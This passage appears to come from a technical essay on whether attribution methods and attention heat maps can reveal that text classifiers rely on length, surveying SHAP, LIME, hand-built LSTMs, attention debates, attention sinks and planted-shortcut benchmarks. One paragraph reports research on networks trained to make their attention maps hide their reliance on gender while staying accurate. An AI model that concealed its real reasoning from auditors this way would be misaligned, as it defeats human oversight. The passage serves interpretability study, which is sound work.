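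The proof fails if the output depends on where the missing words were, and an option in SHAP creates that dependence. The option replaces a run of neighbouring masked tokens with a single mask, so each pair of neighbouring masks shortens the text by one token, and the two words in the pair share the credit for that token. With this option and without its content terms, the invented model has a base value of −4.9, its output for a single mask. The exact Shapley value is 0.1 for every word except the first and the last, which have only one neighbour each and receive 0.05. A reader might conclude that the first and last words affect the model's output less because of what they say. The default setting is "auto", so users may not know whether their masks are shortening the text.

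### LIME and the intercept

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what the default version of LIME computes. For each altered copy of the text, LIME picks how many distinct words to remove, chooses that many at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. The weight of a copy depends only on how many distinct words are missing. With enough copies, the coefficient of word $j$ approaches

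$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c_d}\Big\{\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + \sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f]\Big\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the weight of a copy, $f$ is the model's output for it, and $z_j$ is 1 if the copy still contains word $j$ and 0 otherwise. The remaining constants depend only on the number of distinct words and one setting of the method. If the output depends only on how many distinct words are left in the copy, $\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f]$ is the same for every word, and so is the coefficient.

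LIME's linear model also has an intercept, a constant that belongs to no word, as described in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). Because the output in the invented example is already linear in the words, LIME would recover the numbers in the table almost exactly. Under deletion, the intercept would be −5.0 and the coefficients 0.101 and 0.099. Under masking, the intercept would be 3.0 and the coefficients ±0.001. The explanation toolkit ferret, built for transformers, lets users choose between masking and removing tokens in its version of LIME, and a comment in the code warns that the results differ.

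The default version of LIME is biased toward repeated words. If "the" occurs six times, deleting it shortens the text by six tokens, and its coefficient is about 0.6 instead of 0.1. The heat map of a length-reliant model would then highlight the most frequent words, usually ones such as "the" and "and", which might at least make a reader suspicious. LIME also normally presents only the largest coefficients, which can hide how similar the others are. Mardaoui and Garreau illustrate the method with a restaurant review and its six largest coefficients. Six words picked out of 80 seem to explain the decision, even if the other 74 scored almost the same.

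LIME can still work well for models that base their decisions on words. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that it gives large coefficients to the right words for simple decision trees that test whether particular words are present, and their result for linear models is similarly favourable.

### Thresholds and gradients

In the invented model, each additional word raises the logit by the same amount. A network trained on reviews with a sharp length gap may instead learn a threshold. Suppose the logit is 3 for texts of 50 words or more and −3 for shorter ones. Deleting one word from an 80-word text leaves 79, so the logit stays at 3 and every leave-one-out score is zero. The scores are also zero at every other length except 50, which makes it look as if no word matters. In a text of exactly 50 words, deleting any word lowers the logit from 3 to −3, so each word scores 6. These scores add up to 300,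 although deleting all 50 words would change the logit by only 6.

Length contributes nothing to the gradients in either model, because shifting a token's vector slightly doesn't change the number of tokens. Integrated gradients also miss the effect of length if the baseline is 80 zero vectors and the model counts each one as a token. The baseline output then already includes the length effect, as it does under masking, so the scores divide up only the effect of the content.

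Exact Shapley values under deletion handle the switch correctly by their own standard, giving each of the 80 words 6/80, or 0.075. But software often estimates these values from a sample of random orders. In each order, the fiftieth word added gets the whole 6 and the others get nothing. With 100 random orders, about 23 of the 80 words can be expected to score zero, and about three to score at least 0.24, more than three times the correct value. The heat map would show strong contrasts and a few apparent keywords, all produced by chance, and another run would highlight different words.

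### The base value before the colours

These examples suggest writing down the output, the base value, and the lowest and highest token scores before looking at the colours. In the invented example with masking, these are 3.0, 3.0, −0.001 and +0.001. The output was the same with every word masked, so the words can't have determined it. With deletion, the four numbers are 3.0, −5.0, 0.099 and 0.101. The words together account for a change of 8.0, but their scores span only 0.002 around an average of 0.1, so it hardly mattered which words they were.

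The spread of the scores is more informative than their sum. Two words with scores of +2 and −2 also leave the output equal to the base value, but removing either word would change the output considerably.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that Shapley scores start from the base value, while a user often wants to know why the output is above or below some cut-off, which in the invented model is a logit of 0. The usual baselines don't let the user choose that reference value, so the paper argues for a neutral baseline instead. An 80-word text in the invented model has no neutral baseline of the same length, because the logit stays between 2.92 and 3.08 whatever the words are.

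The check can suggest that a model relies on length, but it can't prove it. A high base value may mean that one class is much more common, or that the network produces odd outputs when given a long row of masks. Nearly equal scores could come from a text in which many words make similar contributions. It helps to compare base values across texts of different lengths. Under masking, the invented model's base value rises from −3.0 at 20 words to 0 at 50 and 3.0 at 80, which class balance can't explain. For estimated Shapley values, a second run with different random orders shows how much of the spread in scores is noise.

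### Networks built by hand

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) applies the same approach to working neural networks instead of a formula. Hao set every parameter by hand instead of training, so he knew what each network computed and which symbols its heat map should highlight. He then applied five methods: occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs.

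One of the networks reads strings of the letters a and b and decides whether there are more a's than b's. It counts with a single memory cell, whose value rises by about 0.46 for every a and falls by the same amount for every b. The heat map should give all letters scores of about the same size, with opposite signs for a and b.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients matched this expectation fully. Occlusion got the signs right but gave the rarer letter smaller scores. The plain gradient gave every letter zero, because Hao added up the gradient's components for each letter, and in this network the two components are equal and opposite. If he had used the gradient's size instead, as many heat maps do, every letter, whether a or b, would have received the same non-zero score.

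Relevance propagation returned zeros for any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's, because the counter is back at zero after such a stretch and the method passes no relevance back through a cell whose value is zero. Hao tested this explanation by making the counter less exact, using 1,000 random strings that each began with a balanced stretch. Among versions of the network that classified 100.0% of the strings correctly, the share of strings whose openings scored zero ranged from 22.0% to 99.8%, and it rose as the counter became more precise. The method is therefore a poor choice for detecting reliance on length, since it works less well the more exactly the network counts.

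All five methods also gave zeros when Hao asked for an explanation of the score for "false" instead of "true". That score is a constant in this network. A string is false because it has too few a's, but its letters affect only the score for "true".

Hao's network subtracts the number of b's from the number of a's, so its count equals the string's length only when every letter is an a. For such strings, Hao's formulas give a small working example of a length-reliant LSTM. With ten a's, integrated gradients give each letter a score of 0.1. Occlusion gives each about 0.0003 and gradient times input about 0.00015, because the network's final tanh function is nearly flat at that point, as it would be for the switch. The three methods differ in how much importance they assign to the letters, but each gives all ten the same score.

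These methods respond to the count because of how the network produces it. The network increases the cell by multiplying the letter's vector by a weight, so a zero vector adds nothing and replacing a letter with zeros works like deletion. A network could also count by adding a constant at every step, whatever the letter. Zeroed letters would then still count, and occlusion and integrated gradients would return zeros, even though both networks would classify every string of a's the same way.

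Hao demonstrated such a conflict with two networks for another task. Both detect whether a string of the letters a to d contains certain pairs in order, such as an a somewhere before a b. The first network keeps running counts of letters and pairs. The second simulates an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states, and overwrites its memory at each letter. The two networks classify every string identically. On the counter network, occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients generally highlighted the letters that formed the pairs. On the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and relevance propagation highlighted only the last letter, and integrated gradients followed no obvious pattern.

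In a second test, Hao measured the difference by repeatedly removing the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. On average, this requires removing 42.7% of the letters if each choice is the best possible and 96.1% if the choices are random. With integrated gradients scores, it took 47.5% for the counter network and 94.9% for the automaton network.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover Hao's two networks, which agree only on the strings they are meant to read. Integrated gradients also evaluate the networks on fractions of letters between the baseline and the input, where the two behave differently. Even versions of the counter network whose step sizes differed by less than 0.001 received visibly different heat maps. Something similar may happen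 in trained networks. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart-trace classifiers, compared networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. However, those networks may have learned somewhat different things, which Hao's design rules out.

Hao states in the abstract that all five methods fail to produce the expected explanations. This is true across the four networks he built, but on the counting task two of the methods succeeded completely and a third came close. Hao also cites earlier work by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav in which LSTMs learned by themselves to use memory cells as counters, so the counting network may be more realistic than the automaton. Attribution can respond correctly to a count, but when the count includes all tokens, a correct map is uniform, and the reader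 still has to recognise what the uniformity means.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) gives a more general reason for caution. Its theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler models, the model's scores are the sums of the simpler models' scores.

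The theorem is about using such scores to infer how a model behaves near a given input, for example whether the output would rise if one feature increased slightly. Consider a model with a single feature, whose output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness forces the feature's score to be 1, whether the output at the actual input is still rising, has levelled off or has begun to fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem persists with many features, provided the class of possible models is rich enough, a condition they say neural networks easily meet. Any rule for reading the scores can then do no better than random guessing in the worst case. If the rule detects a behaviour 80% of the time when it is present, there are models without that behaviour for which it raises a false alarm at least 80% of the time.

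The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that completeness and linearity can't guarantee that SHAP scores are informative, but it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative for a typical trained network. It excludes linear models, for which the scores determine the behaviour. It also doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, and it assumes continuous inputs, whereas words are discrete. The paper's experiments use tabular data and images, not text.

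The theorem isn't needed to explain the case of length. It concerns scores that don't determine what the model does with a feature, and length isn't one of the features. The heat map misleads even for the invented classifier, where the model is very simple and the Shapley values are exact. The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend still applies. They advise users to decide what they want to know about the model and then run it repeatedly on inputs that differ in that respect. For length, that means texts with more or fewer tokens.

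## Do attention weights show what the model used?

Attention weights may cancel out entirely in a network that counts tokens. They can still seem more trustworthy than scores computed afterwards, because they are part of the network's own calculation.

### Why the weights can cancel out

Take a two-way LSTM like the one that read the film review, and suppose it has learned to count in both directions. At token $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens, the forward pass has counted $t$ tokens and the backward pass $n-t+1$, so the hidden state is the pair $(t,\; n-t+1)$. The attention layer mixes these pairs, and the final layer adds the two numbers in the mixture:

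$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\,\big[t + (n-t+1)\big] = (n+1)\sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_t = n+1$$

The position $t$ cancels and the weights sum to 1, so the result is $n+1$ whatever the weights are. In a text of five words, the pairs are (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1), and each adds up to 6.

| Attention weights on the five words | Mixture of hidden states | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | (3, 3) | 6 |
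| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | (2, 4) | 6 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | (1.65, 4.35) | 6 |

If the final layer then multiplies the sum by 0.1 and subtracts 5.1, the logit is −4.5, the same value the length part of the invented classifier gives for five words. The heat map could highlight any word in the text and still display the weights correctly.

Training wouldn't correct this. Let $u_t$ be the sum of the two counts at token $t$. The derivative of the logit with respect to the relevance score $s_t$ is

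$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} = 0.1\,\alpha_t\Big(u_t - \sum_j \alpha_j u_j\Big)$$

Every $u_t$ equals $n+1$, so the derivative is zero and the training error can't change the scores. They stay roughly where they were when the network learned to count. They might be close to their random starting values, or date from an earlier stage of training when the network still relied on words, in which case the heat map would look sensible.

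A real LSTM passes its counts through tanh, so the sum isn't exactly constant. But if each token adds 0.001 to a cell, the two tanh values add up to 0.292 at either end of a 300-token text and 0.299 in the middle. The attention weights could then change the result by about 2% at most.

Other ways of counting produce other heat maps. In a one-way LSTM, only the last hidden state contains the full count, so the attention layer would have to put nearly all its weight on the last word, whatever that word was. The attention head described earlier, which measures length by giving every token the weight $1/n$, would produce a uniform map.

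### Comparing attention with other scores

To test attention weights on real tasks, Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs on seven binary classification datasets, from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights show which words mattered, the weights should roughly agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores.

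They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether two methods put each pair of words in the same order. The correlation is 1 if the methods agree on every pair and 0 if they agree and disagree on equal numbers of pairs. The table gives their average correlation for each class in six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, simple encoder |
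|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
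| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

On IMDB, a correlation of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, they agreed on only about 55% of pairs. The last column is for an encoder that processes each word separately, so a hidden state contains nothing about the neighbouring words. Agreement was much higher with that encoder, which suggests that the low agreement comes from the LSTM's mixing of words rather than from attention itself.

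A low correlation shows that two methods disagree, but not which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace say that they don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth, but they point out that those two generally agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention. This comparison also helps answer the objection that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, since the noise should lower all the correlations alike. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, and that nobody can say objectively how high the correlation should be.

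The comparison wouldn't work for the counting network. Its gradients are zero and its leave-one-out scores are all equal, so neither gives an importance ranking to compare with the attention weights. If the network also responded slightly to content, that small response would determine the whole correlation.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review, the median change was 0.006. Many texts showed similarly small changes even when one word had most of the attention and the heat map would have highlighted it as the reason for the decision. The clearest exception was the positive class in the Diabetes dataset, where shuffling changed the output considerably. They suspect that a few telltale words identify these patients.

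Next, they searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but give almost the same output, within 0.01 for the classification tasks. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts they reached a divergence close to the maximum, though Diabetes was again the exception. The second heat map of the film review, which emphasises "was" instead of "waste", comes from this search.

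In the counting network, shuffling the attention weights would not change the output, and the search would find weights near the maximum divergence for every text of more than a few words. Both tests would therefore give people reason not to trust its heat map. But they wouldn't show that the network counts, because the film review classifier gives almost the same results and there is no evidence that it relies on length. If an LSTM spreads the evidence of "waste" over all its hidden states, changing their attention weights also makes little difference to the output.

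### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results but object to the experiments with changed weights. They first argue that attention isn't independent of the rest of the network. Training adjusts the attention layer together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and chose new ones separately for each text. There may be no single network that would produce all those weights. Jain and Wallace admit that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

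Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Because an average IMDB review has 179 attention weights that combine into a single number, many different sets of weights will give the same result. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", a map that highlights either phrase might be a fair explanation.

Both objections are reasonable for a classifier that reads the words, but neither justifies treating the counting network's heat map as an explanation. The network's attention layer could produce any weights without affecting the output, so a complete, trainable network exists for each alternative map, and none of these maps explains the decision.

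Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests as alternatives to arbitrarily changing the weights. The first replaces the learned weights with uniform ones and retrains the network to check whether it needs attention. The second trains eight copies of the network from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary from that randomness alone. The third uses the trained LSTM's attention weights in a simpler network, which processes each word separately and combines the results in proportion to those weights. The simpler network should perform better if the weights identify useful words. The fourth trains a complete adversarial network to imitate the original network's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original ones.

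The F1 scores below are for the LSTM with learned and uniform weights, and for the simpler network with weights from various sources. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets after the uniform-weights test.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simpler network, uniform weights | Simpler network, its own learned weights | Simpler network, LSTM's weights | Simpler network, adversary's weights |
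|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

On AG News, uniform weights lowered the score by only 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such datasets can't settle the debate, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On Diabetes, uniform weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, and the LSTM's weights raised the simpler network's score from 0.404 to 0.753. This is the best evidence in favour of attention, because a network that can't use context did almost as well as the LSTM when it had the LSTM's weights. Those weights must therefore identify words relevant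 to the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter did find adversarial networks, though their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. On IMDB, one of these networks scored 0.906 with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights. The adversary whose weights guided the simpler network diverged further, by 0.615, and still scored 0.905. With those weights, the simpler network scored only 0.700, far worse than with uniform ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that adversarial weights aren't equally good explanations. It also means that a network can score this high while its attention weights point away from the useful words, so high accuracy is not a reason to trust a heat map.

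### Which of the four tests would expose the counting network?

The counting network would perform exactly as before with uniform weights, so this test would correctly show that it doesn't depend on its learned weights. But the AG News classifier barely depends on its learned weights either. Training the counting network from different starting points might produce very different heat maps, because its weights don't matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw the same variation for discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis. An adversary could match all of the counting network's outputs with any attention weights. On SST, too, an adversary's weights could diverge almost without limit from the original model's without making the predictions worse.

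The guided network would be more informative. Arbitrary weights should help it no more than uniform ones, which would show that they don't identify useful words. But this test can also be wrong in the other direction, because it shows whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, not whether the LSTM used them. Suppose the attention layer learned to favour words such as "superb" and "waste" early in training, before the LSTM switched to counting. Those weights would help the guided network and pass the test, although the LSTM's decisions now depended on length.

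None of the four tests changes a text's length, so none can show that length is the cause. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider attention weights defensible as plausible explanations, but don't claim that they are always faithful. They write that the adversarial networks should give pause to anyone looking for the one true account of a decision.

### When a network does need attention

Medical records are a harder case for critics of attention, because attention improves the predictions of networks that read them. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, predicted readmission to intensive care, death within a year, complications after hip or knee surgery, and 25 types of acute illness. Adding attention to an LSTM raised the AUC (the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one) by 0.08 to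 0.13, including a rise from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year.

The attention weights still agreed only modestly with gradients, with average correlations from 0.24 to 0.49. The researchers then replaced the attention weights at test time with weights from a logistic regression, a linear model that gives a word the same coefficient in every text. Predictions of knee complications became slightly better (0.79 to 0.81), those of readmission slightly worse (0.71 to 0.69), and those of acute illness clearly worse (0.86 to 0.81). The learned weights had some value, but very different weights often worked about as well. A network may therefore need attention to filter thousands of words, but not the particular weights shown on the heat map.

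These records averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens, depending on the task. Jain and colleagues report average length by task but not by class, so it's unclear whether sicker patients had longer records and whether length helped the predictions.

### Erasing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights show which hidden states mattered to the final layer, not whether each hidden state represents its word. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible categories.

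Erasing the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, which is a point in favour of attention. But in a network that computes attention over sentences, neither erasure changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. Most of these texts had ten sentences or fewer, so the sentence with the highest weight was a considerable part of the text, though a topic can be obvious from any one of several sentences.

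The researchers therefore erased weights, starting with the highest, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change it after few erasures. In every model with an encoder, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight needed fewer erasures than ranking by attention for some texts and more for others, but the texts where it needed fewer were at least 1.6 times as numerous. With a recurrent encoder and attention over single words, the decision often didn't change until most of the weights were erased. It changed much sooner with an encoder that reads only two neighbours on each side, and sooner still with no encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports the suspicion that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few words across the whole text.

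In the counting network, erasing weights would have no effect until none was left, because a single hidden state is enough to give $n+1$. Erasing a weight doesn't shorten the text, since the encoder has already read every word. When no weights are left, Serrano and Smith replace the mixture with zeros, which in the example above gives a logit of −5.1. Under every ranking, a long text would change from positive to negative only at this last step. A short text would be negative throughout, and their procedure excludes such texts. In some of their own recurrent models, the decisions for many texts also stayed the same until nearly all the weights were erased, so late changes don't prove that a network counts words.

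### Attention that conceals a reason

Low attention to a word doesn't show that the model ignored it. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that networks can rely on words while giving them almost no attention. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. An ordinary LSTM gave 50.3% of its attention to words that reveal gender. An LSTM trained to give those words little attention gave them 0.08% and was equally accurate, at 96.4%. Without those words, accuracy was about 93%.

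The researchers showed heat maps from these networks to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

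The network didn't need attention to the gender words because its recurrent encoder had already passed their information to neighbouring words. In a related task that depended entirely on pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, and the LSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. The accuracy of a network without an encoder fell to about 50%. Training had instead made that network's pronoun vectors larger, so even a tiny weight on them had a large effect.

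An auditor might become suspicious if all the gender words were blank, but a map with no sign of length looks normal.

### Attention sinks in today's transformers

The experiments so far mostly concern networks with a single layer of attention. Llama 3.1 405B, a transformer from Meta, has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each, or 16,128 heads in total. Each token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens, so the heads compute about 81 million weights for a prompt of 100 tokens. A heat map with one colour per token has to select from these weights or average them, and much of what it shows may have little to do with the words.

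One reason attention weights can fail to show what the model used is the *attention sink*, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. It is usually the first token, often a marker placed at the start of every text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to it. The paper cites Qiu and colleagues, who found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

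*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker's value vector, which the head would add to the current token, is very small, so a large weight on the marker means the head does almost nothing.

Sinks become more common as models grow. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the largest model goes to the first token, but the 78% they report is the share of heads above that threshold. That share implies an average weight on the first token of at least 63% across all heads.

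The sink depends more on a token's position than on which token it is. When the researchers trained small models without a fixed opening marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first. When a model had always seen the marker in training, removing the marker eliminated the sink and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on stretches of text only 128 tokens long and common in those trained on longer ones. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much the layers mix information between tokens. In Gemma, changing "greatest" to "best" affected the other tokens much more when the marker was missing.

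*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds a structural reason: every later token can attend to the first one, but the first can attend only to itself. It also cautions that research on sinks is recent and has no definitive answers yet. One open question is whether a sink is really inactive. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis reporting that the sink carries structured information about the whole input and influences what the model writes.

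That would matter for length, which is also a property of the whole input. In the attention head that counts with uniform weights, the opening marker carries the entire signal, although its weight is tiny in a long text. In Gemma's apostrophe head, a weight near 1 on the same kind of marker has almost no effect. The weights alone therefore don't show how much effect a marker has, and a heat map that omits the marker to make the words easier to see would hide both cases.

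### Beyond raw weights

One improvement is to take the value vectors into account. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector that token $j$ supplies. They measure its contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. In BERT, an early and widely used transformer, the marker that separates two passages had received a remarkable amount of attention in earlier studies. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its vectors tended to be small exactly where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributed little. Common words also had smaller vectors than rare ones, a pattern that hardly appeared in the weights.

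This method would do well on the counting head, correctly showing that the words contribute nothing and everything comes from the marker. It would do worse on the two-way LSTM. With uniform weights on five words, the weighted pairs have lengths of 1.02 at either end and 0.85 in the middle, so the first and last words would seem most important. But each pair adds the same amount, 1.2, to the sum that decides the output. The method can mislead in this way because a vector's length includes differences that may not affect later layers.

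Other methods follow attention through all the layers. *Attention rollout* averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar A$, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes, and mixes it with the identity matrix $I$, because each token also keeps part of its own vector:

$$\hat A = 0.5\,\bar A + 0.5\, I$$

Multiplying these matrices across all layers estimates each input token's share in the final representation. *Attention flow* treats the same weights as pipe capacities in a network and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains.

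*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) found that attention rollout and attention flow agreed more closely with gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens than raw attention did. This is encouraging for models that rely on words, but it isn't evidence that either method can detect reliance on text length, because gradients and blanking out tokens both miss it.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that its results describe propagation through the attention weights, not how the hidden states develop. Rollout also ignores the size of the value vectors, so an inactive sink can seem influential, and it gives the same map whichever class is being explained. On a question-answering dataset, *AtMan* (2023) compared rollout with its own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect. Rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, against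 73.7 for AtMan, but its inventors had designed it for a different type of transformer. The same paper judged attention flow too computationally demanding for large language models.

Suppose a transformer counted tokens with uniform attention in all its heads. After $L$ layers, rollout would assign each word in an $n$-token text a share of $(1-2^{-L})/n$ in the representation used for the model's decision. For 12 layers and 80 tokens, that is about 0.0125 per word, so the map would be flat. A 20-token text with the opposite verdict would also produce a flat map, at about 0.05 per word.

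Gradients can make attention maps specific to one class, and some methods combine gradients with relevance propagation. How well this works for a network that relies on length depends on how the network counts. In the five-word example, the derivative of the logit with respect to each attention weight is 0.6 if we treat the weights as independent. Multiplying each weight by its gradient therefore gives the same arbitrary heat map, scaled by 0.6.

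## Do attribution methods find a shortcut that is known to be there?

On ordinary data, nobody knows for certain what a trained network relies on, so nobody can tell whether its heat map is correct. Hao avoided this problem by building networks by hand. Other researchers add a shortcut to the data, train a network in the usual way, confirm that it relies on the shortcut, and then check whether the heat map highlights it.

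The check is necessary because a network may ignore a planted shortcut when the original content predicts the label just as well. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this fault in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds against different backgrounds. A network could classify the images accurately from the animal alone or from the background alone, so there was no single correct heat map.

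Their remedy is to make the original content useless for predicting the labels. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a network that uses only the original content can't expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. Then they modify each input according to its new label. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels don't depend on the original content, so high accuracy can only come from the modification.

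They tried this on beer reviews, using an LSTM with attention much like the one used on the film review. In reviews with a positive label they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the", and in the others they changed them all to "a". The network classified more than 97% of new reviews correctly, so it must have relied on these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3% over eleven training runs, still barely more than they would get if attention were spread evenly.

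### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on three datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They copied randomly chosen texts, inserted special tokens that occurred nowhere else, and set each copy's label by one of three rules.

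- *Single token*: the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- *Token in context*: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also in the text.
- *Ordered pair*: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

These copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token alone was informative.

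They then trained an LSTM and BERT on each mixed dataset and tested them on new texts that all contained the shortcut. These texts' labels were unrelated to their original content. Networks trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the texts correctly, while networks trained on the unaltered data got 50% right. On ordinary texts, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on average. The networks had therefore learned the shortcut alongside the real task, which is how a shortcut would usually go unnoticed in practice.

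Each attribution method then ranked the tokens in every test text, and the researchers measured its precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(x)\, \cap\, \text{planted}(x)\,|}{k}$$

$D$ is the set of test texts, and $k$, which is 1 or 2, is the number of planted tokens that decide the label. If a text has two such tokens and a method ranks only one of them in its top two, the method scores 0.5 for that text. These are the results for the IMDB reviews when the methods explain the logit.

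| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean of components | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
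| Integrated gradients, mask or "unknown" token as baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
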